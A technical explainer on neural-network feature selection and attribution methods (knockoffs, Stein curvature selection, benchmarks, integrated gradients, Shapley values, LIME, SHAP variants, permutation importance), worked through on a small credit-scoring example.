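| 0.5 | 20 | 3 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 7 | 8/28 = 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 22 | 23/45 = 0.51 |

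The rule picks 0.5 from these four thresholds and keeps 20 inputs, of which perhaps three or four are false. The limit applies to the average over many datasets, so any particular list can exceed it.

The extra 1 in the numerator makes the method unsuitable for short lists. Even if no knockoff beats its original, the estimate is 1 divided by the number of selected inputs, so with q = 0.20 the rule selects at least five inputs or none. It could select just L and U, the two inputs the credit model uses, only if the lender accepted a limit of 50%.

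The guarantee holds even if the network is badly trained, although the scores are then mostly noise and the rule selects few inputs or none. It does not hold if the knockoffs are bad. Geneticists have good statistical models of how gene variants occur together, and *Panning for Gold* includes an application to Crohn's disease. Lenders have no comparable model of how income, utilisation, missing values and late payments occur together, so they would have to estimate one. The survey describes work that trains generative networks to produce the knockoffs, but the guarantee then depends on the quality of those networks.

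Exact duplicates cause a different problem, because the method will probably select neither. If H equals U on every row, a valid knockoff of U must also match H on every row, so it is identical to U. U cannot reliably score higher than an exact copy of itself, and the same is true of H. Rejecting both is logically correct, since each adds nothing once the other is known, but a lender that dropped both would lose useful information. Researchers are still developing knockoffs for deep networks, as in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

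### Selecting by average curvature

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, go back to the goal of finding exactly the right inputs, but without using gradient descent to find them. They rely on a formula by the statistician Charles Stein. If x has a standard normal distribution, then for any reasonably smooth function f

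average of f(x)(x² − 1) = average of f″(x)

The right side is the average curvature of f. The left side depends only on the values of x and f(x), which are in the data, so we can measure a function's average curvature without knowing the function. For f(x) = x², the left side is the average of x⁴ minus the average of x², or 3 − 1 = 2, which equals the second derivative of x².

With several inputs, the same calculation gives a matrix. When the inputs are independent and standard normal, the entry for inputs j and k is the average of y·xⱼxₖ over the rows, and the diagonal entry for input j is the average of y(xⱼ² − 1). Each entry estimates an average second derivative. Take y = x₁x₂ + x₃² + x₄, and add a fifth input that does nothing. With unlimited data, the matrix would be:

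| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method computes this matrix, takes its leading eigenvectors (roughly, the directions in which y curves most), and keeps the inputs with large weights in them. Here it would keep x₁, x₂ and x₃ but miss x₄, which affects y only linearly and so adds no curvature.

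Du and colleagues prove that the selection is exactly right with high probability once the number of rows reaches some constant times p², where p is the number of inputs. Doubling the inputs quadruples the rows required for this guarantee. The result does not require choosing the right network architecture, but it assumes that the outcome curves, on average, in every direction that matters.

For wide tables, they first screen the inputs by repeatedly discarding those with the smallest diagonal entries. This reduces the number of rows needed to the order of s log p, where s is the number of relevant inputs and p is the total number of inputs. The reduction is large because going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles log p. But the diagonal contains less information than the full matrix. In the example, the diagonal entries for x₁ and x₂ are zero, so screening could discard these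 inputs and lose the interaction that the full matrix reveals.

The proof excludes such cases by assuming a minimum curvature for each relevant input. As written, this assumption looks slightly too weak, because it concerns the average absolute curvature, while the diagonal entries average the curvature with its sign. For example, the curvature of x³ is 6x, which has a large average absolute value but averages to zero, so x³ would meet the condition and still have a diagonal entry of zero. For linear effects, Du and colleagues recommend an older screening method based on correlations, and a cautious user would probably run both methods.

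The simulations used 100 to 5,000 rows and 200 to 5,000 inputs, of which five were relevant. With 200 inputs, the new method did especially well when rows were scarce. With more rows, it matched Deep Feature Selection, another network-based method, and beat LassoNet on the function with the most complicated interactions. As the number of inputs grew to 1,000, LassoNet was nearly perfect on the simplest function but got much worse on the other four. The new method was more than ten times faster than LassoNet, including the time to train a final network on the selected inputs.

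The comparison probably favors the new method. All five functions combine terms with plenty of curvature, such as squares, fourth powers and cosines. Du and colleagues also ran LassoNet with its default settings, and they acknowledge that tuning might have helped the competing methods. They still use gradient descent to decide how many inputs to keep, because they train a network for each candidate number and compare the errors.

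Their test on real data is less encouraging. They looked for gene variants associated with cognitive test scores in 755 people from an Alzheimer's study, after a simpler filter had reduced the candidates to 377. The new method, LassoNet and Deep Feature Selection each selected 24 variants, but the new method shared only two with each of the others. Two random lists of 24 from 377 would share 1.5 on average. Neighbouring variants often carry the same information, so the methods may agree more about genes than about variants, but there is little sign that they found the same signal. The guarantee doesn't help either, because the square of 377 is about 142,000, far more than 755, and because the method treated gene variants as normally distributed when they come in counts of 0, 1 or 2. Yes-or-no inputs such as L and U also aren't normally distributed.

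### Two benchmarks with different winners

With real data, nobody knows the right inputs, so a benchmark has to either judge selections by another measure or use artificial data. In 2023, Cherepanova and colleagues took the first approach, using 12 real datasets to which they added three kinds of extra columns: random noise, copies of the original inputs with noise added, and second-order inputs, which are products of two original inputs. Each method ranked all the columns and kept as many as the dataset originally had. The researchers trained a new network on the selected columns and measured its accuracy, or its error on the four regression datasets. They tuned both the selection methods and the final networks, and averaged the results over ten random starts.

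These are the average ranks, from 1 (best) to 9, for a plain network when 75% of the columns were extras:

| Selection method | Random noise | Noisy copies | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| Adaptive group lasso | 4.33 | 4.92 | 2.67 |
| LassoNet | 4.75 | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| One-at-a-time statistical test | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
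| No selection | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |

Pure noise is easy to remove, even by testing one column at a time. That test works poorly on noisy copies, probably because it selects several versions of the strongest inputs. With second-order extras, selecting by XGBoost was on average no better than keeping everything. Products of real inputs carry useful information, which is lost when they are removed. The best method also depends on the network that will use the inputs. For a transformer with 50% random extras, random forest ranked first at 1.75 and XGBoost second at 1.91, while Deep Lasso was at 3.66.

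Ranks don't show how large the differences between methods are. In the second-order test with a plain network, Deep Lasso did better than keeping every column on eight datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. On the classification datasets, its gains were about one or two percentage points. A poor selection could reduce accuracy by much more. On one dataset, the network reached 46% accuracy with the inputs that XGBoost chose, compared with 95% with every column.

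Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, took the other approach and invented the data, so that they knew which inputs were relevant. Each dataset had 1,000 rows. In one, the outcome was positive for points on a ring defined by two inputs. Another was a continuous version of XOR, and two more combined these patterns. They added random columns until there were 2,048 in total. The score is the percentage of the relevant inputs that a method placed at the top of its ranking, counting only as many places as there were relevant inputs, averaged over all table widths:

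| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring + XOR | Ring + XOR + sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 | 55 | 89 | 85 |
| mRMR | 100 | 13 | 82 | 75 |
| LassoNet | 35 | 82 | 45 | 64 |
| Relief | 40 | 73 | 37 | 44 |
| DeepPINK | 17 | 17 | 20 | 28 |
| Random guessing (calculated) | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |

mRMR is a filter that favours inputs with high relevance to the outcome and little overlap with each other. Relief is a filter that compares each row with its nearest neighbours in the same class and in the other class. Random guessing scores as high as 18% because the narrowest tables contain few or no irrelevant inputs.

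Random forests did best on every dataset except XOR. A tree chooses one split at a time, which works on the ring data because each relevant input's values are distributed differently inside and outside the ring. On XOR, no single split helps, so the first split doesn't favor the relevant inputs. LassoNet's 82% on XOR is the score it would get if it found both inputs at every width up to 512 and neither at 1,024 or 2,048. The paper concludes that random forests and Relief both outperform the network methods outside XOR, but the scores don't support this for Relief, which LassoNet beat on both combined datasets. The published version, *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024), added 11 real datasets. It names random forests, mRMR, LassoNet and TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values from trees, as the best methods.

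DeepPINK did no better than guessing on three of the four datasets. Its guarantee limits false selections but doesn't promise to find the true ones, so this result doesn't contradict it. Passemiers and colleagues measured only the ranking, and a ranking from a network that has learned nothing is random. Training was a problem for other networks too. On the ring data, every model except the random forest predicted at close to chance level once there were more than 32 columns. Ten attribution methods applied to trained networks all scored between 23% and 27% there, which suggests that the networks limited the scores, not the attribution methods.

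The results of the two benchmarks conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Passemiers and colleagues added only columns of pure noise in these four tests, and tree rankings also did well with pure noise in the other benchmark. Deep Lasso's biggest advantage over trees came with second-order extra columns, but Passemiers and colleagues tested neither these columns nor Deep Lasso. Their task was also much harder for a network. At the extreme, only 2 of 2,048 columns mattered and there were 1,000 rows to learn from, while Cherepanova and colleagues used larger datasets in which at least a quarter of the columns were original inputs. Passemiers and colleagues also used small networks of fixed size, while Cherepanova and colleagues carefully tuned the size of theirs. A random forest is the safer choice for a short, wide table unless the signal is mostly interactions. Deep Lasso has the better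 record when there are many engineered inputs and enough rows to train a good network.

### Selection for tabular foundation models

Both benchmarks predate the strongest tabular foundation models, which seem to need much less help from feature selection. Wu and colleagues still found a small gain with TabPFN v3, but it came from picking the best of all their treatments with hindsight. The four selection methods among these treatments had a median effect of zero on classification, where they helped in 5 of 31 combinations of method and dataset. On regression they helped in none of 20, and the median error rose by 0.93%.

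One of the four, principal component analysis, replaces the inputs with combinations of them rather than selecting among them. The others had little to remove from the study's small tables. On a dataset of aircraft wing noise with five inputs, choosing inputs by their relation to the outcome roughly doubled TabPFN v3's error, from 1.01 to 1.99. This is good evidence against routinely pruning small tables that somebody has already curated, but little evidence about a lender's table with 2,000 columns.

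In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) of TD Bank gave TabPFN synthetic data with two informative inputs and increased the total number of columns from 4 to 512. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, stayed high throughout. It also stayed high when they mislabelled as many as 35% of the rows in a 16-column table. They did not compare TabPFN with other models. TabPFN was also pretrained on synthetic tables that included uninformative columns, so these conditions may be close to ideal for it.

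Adding up to 128 nonlinear transformations of the two informative inputs did not reduce accuracy, but it shifted attention weight from the originals to the transformed copies. SHAP, the family of methods that estimate Shapley values for a model's inputs, also assigned some of the importance to the copies. With only eight copies, one of the two original inputs fell out of SHAP's top two. A lender using such a model may therefore have a reason to remove redundant inputs even if this does not improve accuracy, because otherwise the explanation of a loan refusal may divide the importance of one underlying cause among several overlapping columns.

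### Searching 1,072 financial indicators

Selection still matters a great deal when the goal is a simple model. *L0 Feature Selection via Monte Carlo Tree Search in High-Dimensional Financial Regression* (Mouangue and Cazenave, 2026) uses linear regression to explain the weekly return of the Nasdaq-100 share index, with 1,072 candidate inputs. Its search builds each subset by adding one input at a time at random, with probabilities that shift towards choices that appeared in the best subsets so far. It fits an ordinary regression to each finished subset and scores it by R², the share of variance explained, on later data. If two subsets score about the same, it ranks the smaller one higher, and then the one with less overlap between inputs.

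The final test covered January 2024 to March 2026:

| Method | Inputs | R² on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, no selection | 1,072 | 0.525 |
| Forward selection | 5 | 0.249 |
| Lasso | 60 | 0.631 |
| Tree search, average single run | 19 | 0.668 |
| Tree search, 12 runs combined | 59 | 0.696 |

Forward selection stopped early, probably because many of these inputs help only in combination. For example, in one of the best subsets from the search, the recent average of the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, has a large negative weight, and its value five days earlier has a large positive weight. Together they measure a change in expected volatility. The Lasso penalises large coefficients, so it discourages such opposing pairs.

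This is an explanation of returns, not a forecast, because many of the inputs come from the same days as the return. The advantage over the Lasso is also less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. The tests compare repeated runs of the search on the same 562 trading days, so they don't measure how much the results would vary in another period. Each day's outcome is a five-day return, so those days contain only about 112 returns that don't overlap. The search took 28 minutes after 11 hours of tuning, while the Lasso took less than a second. When Mouangue and Cazenave forced the Lasso down to 14–16 inputs, its R² fell to between 0.39 and 0.43, but the stronger penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the remaining inputs. They do not report refitting those inputs without the penalty, which would have shown how much of the gap came from choosing worse inputs.

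## Attributing one prediction to its inputs

Feature selection determines which inputs a model can use, but it does not explain why a particular applicant got a particular score. The example applicant, with L = U = H = 1, scores 0.60 more than the all-zero baseline, and 0.30 of that comes from L and U jointly. The main attribution methods differ in how they divide that 0.30 and, when inputs are correlated, in how they define an absent input.

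### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the score with respect to each input. For the credit model,

∂f/∂L = 0.20 + 0.30U

∂f/∂U = 0.10 + 0.30L

and the gradient for H is zero. At the applicant's values this gives 0.50 for L, 0.40 for U and 0 for H. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the input's value, as one would multiply a coefficient by its input in a linear model. All three inputs equal 1 here, so the numbers stay the same.

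The attributions to L and U add up to 0.90, although the score rose by only 0.60. Each correctly measures how much the score would fall if only that input were set to zero, which is 0.50 for L and 0.40 for U. Both decreases include the 0.30 that L and U contribute only in combination, so the sum counts it twice.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero, because it is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The estimate is exact here because the formula is linear in each input separately. It can be far off in a network whose output is not linear in each input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from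 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method attributes none of the increase to x. A credit model could easily behave like this. If risk climbs with utilisation up to 80% and then levels off, the gradient for utilisation is zero for an applicant at 95%, even though high utilisation may have caused the rejection.

Gradient times input can also jump. For the function max(0, x − 10), the attribution to x is 0 when x is just below 10 and a little more than 10 when x is just above 10, even though the output barely changes.

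### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to average the gradient over the whole way from the baseline to the applicant instead of reading it at the end. With baseline x′ and applicant x, the attribution to input j is

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from x′ to x. For the example applicant, all three inputs equal α along the way, so

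L: ∫₀¹ (0.20 + 0.30α) dα = 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35

U: ∫₀¹ (0.10 + 0.30α) dα = 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25

and H gets 0. The total is 0.60, as it should be. This property is called completeness: the attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′). It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise. It also fixes the flat-region problem, because the path crosses the region where the function was still climbing.

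Software approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct one, and they recommend checking this each time. With their formula, the total for the credit model is 0.60 + 0.30/m, so 20 points give 0.615.

The path runs through applicants who cannot exist, such as one with half a late payment. The two versions of the credit model, with LU and with max(0, L + U − 1), score such applicants differently. In the second version, the gradient for L is 0.20 for the first half of the path and 0.50 for the second half. The average is also 0.35, but only by coincidence. Two networks can give every real applicant the same score and still have different integrated gradients.

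The choice of baseline matters more. If the comparison is with someone who also has a late payment but has low utilisation (L = 1, U = 0), the baseline score is 0.30, and U gets the entire 0.40 difference while L gets nothing. Sarpong and Commey (2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*) work through a similar case and conclude that both attributions are valid because they are based on different comparisons. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline, which represents the absence of signal. Credit data have no obvious equivalent, since zero is often a real value. Lenders therefore have to choose a comparison group, and that choice has legal consequences.

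Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, a related method that is faster because it needs only one backward pass through the network. It replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output between baseline and applicant, divided by the change in its input. In the network form of the credit model, the hidden unit's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so this ratio is 0.5. L gets 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.35 and U gets 0.25, the same as before.

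Unlike slopes, DeepLIFT's ratios do not obey the chain rule, so its attributions can depend on how a function is split into layers. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different DeepLIFT attributions. DeepLIFT therefore lacks the property they call implementation invariance.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs. Let v(S) be the score when only the inputs in the set S are present. If an absent input takes its baseline value, then v is 0.10 with no inputs, 0.30 with L, 0.20 with U and 0.70 with both, and adding H never changes it. With d inputs in the full set N, the Shapley value of input j is

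φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The second bracket is what j adds to S. The first is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before j when all the inputs arrive in random order. So the formula is the average of what j adds over all orders. Three inputs have six orders:

| Order | L adds | U adds | H adds |
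|---|---|---|---|
| L before U (LUH, LHU, HLU) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| U before L (ULH, UHL, HUL) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |

The main argument for this rule is that no other satisfies four axioms at once. Each axiom excludes some rule that might otherwise look reasonable:

| Axiom | Requirement | A rule that breaks only this axiom | Its result for L, U, H |
|---|---|---|---|
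| Efficiency | Attributions add up to v(N) − v(no inputs) | Credit each input with the drop from removing it alone | 0.50, 0.40, 0 |
| Symmetry | Inputs that always add the same amount get equal credit | Always add L first, then U, then H | 0.20, 0.40, 0 |
| Dummy | An input that never changes v gets zero | Divide the total equally among all inputs | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Linearity | Attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions | Divide the total equally among the inputs that ever change v | 0.30, 0.30, 0 |

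The example can be used to show the proof of uniqueness. The applicant's score above the baseline is the sum of 0.20L, 0.10U and 0.30LU. By linearity, we can attribute each term separately. In the term 0.20L, U and H get nothing by the dummy axiom, so L gets all 0.20 by efficiency. Likewise, U gets all 0.10 in the term 0.10U. In the term 0.30LU, H gets nothing, so L and U must get 0.15 each by symmetry and efficiency. The totals are 0.35 for L and 0.25 for U. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the general proof works the same way because any v is a weighted sum of such all-or-nothing terms.

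Linearity, the least obvious of the four, is useful when the model is an average of several networks, because their attributions can be averaged too. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, derives the same formula from a different set of properties. The most important is consistency, which requires that an input's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every set of other inputs.

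Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions for this applicant because both divide a product equally among its factors. They differ on other functions, such as min(x₁, x₂). With a zero baseline and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, integrated gradients assign the entire output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", and the axioms can't be used to choose between them, because each method satisfies its own set.

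Exact Shapley values generally need v for all 2^d sets, so for networks with many inputs, software usually estimates them.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the model near one applicant with a simple model that people can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. It generates altered copies of the applicant, gets the model's score for each, gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and fits a linear model g to the scores. The fit minimises

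Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the applicant x and the copy z, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Ω limits the length of the explanation, for example by capping the number of inputs with nonzero coefficients. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

The credit model is small enough to use all eight copies that set some of the inputs to zero, with no random sampling. Let D² be the number of inputs set to zero, and leave out Ω. The coefficients are then

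L: 0.20 + 0.30p, U: 0.10 + 0.30p, H: 0, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²))

Here p is the weighted share of copies in which any given input still has its original value. It falls from 1 for a very narrow neighbourhood to 0.5 for a very wide one:

| Width σ | L | U | H | Score that g gives the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.64 |
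| Very large | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.63 |

LIME reproduces the gradients when its neighbourhood is narrow and the Shapley values when it is wide. The match with the Shapley values depends on the model having no interactions among more than two inputs. For a product of three inputs, LIME with a very wide neighbourhood gives each input a coefficient of 1/4, while the Shapley value is 1/3. As the last column shows, LIME's linear model also no longer gives the applicant the right score when the neighbourhood is wide.

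In this example the width changes the sizes of the coefficients but not their order. In other cases it can change their signs. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default software for tables, which splits each continuous input into four bins and explains the score by whether each input stays in the applicant's bin. On a model of wine quality, one coefficient changed sign as the width varied, so the same input would appear to raise the prediction at one setting and lower it at another. The coefficients settle down at large widths, and the default width, √(0.75d) for d inputs, is usually large enough for this. The paper also states that the coefficients vanish as the width goes to zero. They do not vanish in the fit above, but the default software adds a penalty on large coefficients, and at tiny widths the altered copies have so little weight that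 the penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

They also find that LIME gives unused inputs a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and recovers the coefficients of a linear model up to a constant factor. But two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation even if their scores differ, and an applicant who crosses a bin boundary by a dollar may get quite a different one. Because LIME samples at random, repeated runs also give different explanations. *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that a wider neighbourhood makes the coefficients more stable from run to run but fits the model less closely, so the choice of width is a compromise.

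Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights makes this kind of regression return exact Shapley values. The weights depend on how many inputs a copy keeps. They are infinite for the copies that keep all or none, which forces the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's outputs on those two copies. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, is based on this result.

### Filling in absent inputs

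So far an absent input has taken the value of a single baseline applicant. SHAP usually averages over a population instead, and there are two ways to do this. Write x_S for the applicant's values of the inputs in S, and X for a random member of the population. Then

marginal SHAP: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional SHAP: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Marginal SHAP draws the absent inputs from the population, regardless of the known ones. Conditional SHAP draws them only from people who match the applicant on the known inputs. Many papers call these versions interventional and observational, respectively. The two versions give the same attributions when the inputs are independent.

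Suppose that L and U are independent and that each equals 1 for half of the population. The average score is then 0.325, so there is 0.375 to explain. Suppose also that H always equals L, meaning that everyone with a late payment has a short history and nobody else does. The two versions of v are:

| Known inputs | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| L | 0.50 | 0.50 |
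| U | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| H | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| L and U | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| L and H | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| U and H | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.70 |

They differ only where H is known and L is not. Marginal SHAP treats H as useless there, because the formula ignores it. Conditional SHAP infers L from it. Averaging over the six orders gives:

| | L | U | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.2125 | 0.1625 | 0 |
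| Conditional SHAP | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.10 |

H now gets as much credit as L, even though the model does not use H, and U replaces L as the input with the most credit. L loses credit because it adds nothing when H comes before it. U gains a little because it adds 0.20 when the late payment is already known and 0.125 when it is not. Since both L and H carry that information, at least one of them comes before U in two thirds of the orders, compared with half when only L did.

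More copies would dilute L further. With three identical columns for the late payment, each would get about 0.065 and U would get 0.181. A lender could push late payments down the list of reasons by recording them in several columns, without changing anyone's score.

Inputs that are only partly correlated show a milder effect of the same kind. Chen and colleagues use the linear model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with normally distributed inputs that average zero, and explain its prediction at the point where all three inputs equal 1. If the inputs are independent, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, their conditional attributions are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so a correlation of 0.8 gives 2.4 and 2.6. Their marginal attributions stay at 2 and 3.

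### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumed independent inputs to make the calculation practical, which amounts to marginal SHAP. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that marginal SHAP is theRIGHT definition rather than an approximation, and that trying to improve it by restoring the correlations is a mistake. Their argument is causal. They take an input's effect on a model's output to be what happens when someone sets that input, and setting one argument of a function does not change the others, however correlated they are in the world. Marginal SHAP is the version mostly used in practice. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute it.

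The most direct argument for marginal SHAP is that it gives zero to any input that the model ignores. Conditional SHAP satisfies the dummy axiom for v, but its v depends on the population as well as the model, so an input that the model ignores can still get a nonzero attribution. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives an extreme case. The model is y², and almost everyone has x = 1 and y = 1 or 2, but one rare person has x = y = 5. That person scores 25 against an average of about 2.5, and conditional SHAP gives half of the 22.5 difference to x, which is not in the formula. If x were a protected characteristic, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

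Chen and colleagues tested marginal and conditional SHAP on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by each version of SHAP, and set the top inputs to the population average one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. In a linear model, however, the marginal value of an input is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds change when the input is set to the average. The test therefore measures the same quantity as marginal SHAP, so the result is weaker evidence for the marginal version than it appears. It still illustrates a real danger, because someone following the conditional ranking could try to improve an input that the model ignores.

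Conditional SHAP makes more sense when the model is only a means of learning about the world. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP gave some credit to the dropped genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40. But marginal SHAP also spread the credit when the Lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a related model that keeps correlated inputs together. A researcher can therefore fix the problem by changing the model instead of the attribution method.

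A stronger objection to marginal SHAP is that it relies on the model's scores for impossible applicants. Even when H always equals L, it uses scores for people with a late payment and a long history. This is harmless for f, which ignores H, but a trained network may output anything on rows unlike its training data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a model with two inputs whose data all lie on a ring. The output clearly varies with the first input around the ring, yet that input's marginal SHAP value is zero at every point on it, because they chose the outputs away from the ring to cancel the effect. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation, but it doesn't control the outputs away from the data either.

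Conditional SHAP avoids this because it uses only the scores of people who can exist. A lender whose records always have H = L could have fitted the model 0.10 + 0.20H + 0.10U + 0.30HU, which gives everyone on record the same score as f. Conditional SHAP gives the two models identical attributions, while marginal SHAP moves the whole 0.2125 from L to H. Marginal SHAP is therefore better for explaining the formula the lender runs, and conditional SHAP is better for explaining the pattern that both formulas capture.

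Conditional SHAP is also much harder to compute, because it needs the distribution of the absent inputs given every possible set of known ones. The obvious method is to average the scores of past applicants who match on the known inputs, but with continuous data hardly anyone matches exactly. If every value is unique, any one input identifies the applicant, so whichever input comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over all orderings gives every input the same attribution. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* demonstrates this on a diabetes dataset with ten inputs and a linear model that uses three. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data gave all ten inputs identical attributions. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the results then depend on how close a match has to be.

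Knowing which inputs cause others makes it possible to keep some of the correlations without spreading credit to every correlated input. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) restricts the average to orders in which causes come before their effects. If the lender knew that L caused H, only the three orders with L before H would count, and the conditional values would become 0.20 for L, 0.175 for U and 0 for H. This deliberately gives up the symmetry axiom. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates an input's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other inputs. The distinction matters to an applicant because paying down a card may also change other things the lender measures. But both methods need a causal account of the inputs, which lenders rarely have.

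Marginal SHAP or a fixed baseline is the better default for explaining a refusal, because the formula that produced the refusal does not include H. Conditional SHAP can still serve as a warning. If a sensitive characteristic that the lender left out of the model gets a large conditional attribution, the model may be relying on proxies for it. Chen and colleagues suggest this use, but they add that a simple correlation check can also find proxies.

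## Ranking the inputs of a trained network and dropping the weak ones

A lender whose network uses 200 inputs may want to know which of them matter across all its applicants, and whether it can stop collecting the rest. The usual measures of global importance compare the network with a version that lacks one of its inputs. They differ in how they remove the input, and in whether they measure the change in the network's errors or just in its output.

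We can compare them on the credit model by treating its score f as the outcome to predict, so that the model starts with no error. We also assume that L and U are independent and that each equals 1 for half of the applicants.

### Five measures of global importance

Permutation importance is the rise in error when someone shuffles one column and leaves the model alone. Shuffling L gives half of the applicants the wrong value. Each wrong value moves the score by 0.20 if U = 0 and by 0.50 if U = 1, so the mean squared error rises by

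½ × (0.20² + 0.50²)/2 = 0.0725

The same calculation for U gives ½ × (0.10² + 0.40²)/2 = 0.0425. These numbers measure how much this particular model's accuracy depends on having the correct value of each input.

Permutation importance can capture complex interactions, although *Strategic Inputs* (Zhao, Liu and Parilina, 2025) states that it cannot. With XOR, for example, shuffling either input halves the accuracy. The measure's limitation is that it counts interactions more than once, as when the 0.30LU term raises the importance of both L and U.

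Like marginal SHAP, shuffling relies on the model's output for applicants who cannot exist. Khan (2025), in *Marginal vs Conditional VIM*, notes that permutation-based estimates are biased when inputs are highly correlated, because the models extrapolate poorly to improbable combinations.

Conditional permutation importance avoids this by shuffling L only among applicants who match on all the other inputs. It measures how much L adds to a model that already has the other inputs. If L and U are independent, the importance is still 0.0725. If H copies L, everyone in a matching group has the same L, so the shuffle changes nothing and the importance is zero. Like conditional SHAP, this method needs an estimate of how the inputs depend on each other.

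Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) deletes an input's column, trains a new model and compares the two models' errors on held-out rows. Without L, the best prediction is the average score at the applicant's level of utilisation, 0.20 or 0.45, and the error is 0.03625. This is half the permutation importance, because a wrong value raises the error more than a missing one. If H copies L, the new model uses H instead and its error does not rise, although shuffling L in the old model still raises the error by 0.0725. LOCO is the relevant measure for a lender deciding whether to stop collecting an input. However, it requires a new training run for each input, and a small LOCO score may be noise because networks trained from different random starts differ.

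SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2020, applies the Shapley formula to the model's accuracy over the population. The value of a set of inputs is the reduction in expected error from knowing them, with the others averaged out. With no inputs, the best prediction is 0.325 for everyone and the error is 0.0519. Knowing L reduces the error by 0.0306 if L comes first and by 0.0363 if it comes after U. L's SAGE value is the average of these, 0.0334, and U's is 0.0184. The two values add up to 0.0519, so SAGE divides the model's total predictive power among its inputs.

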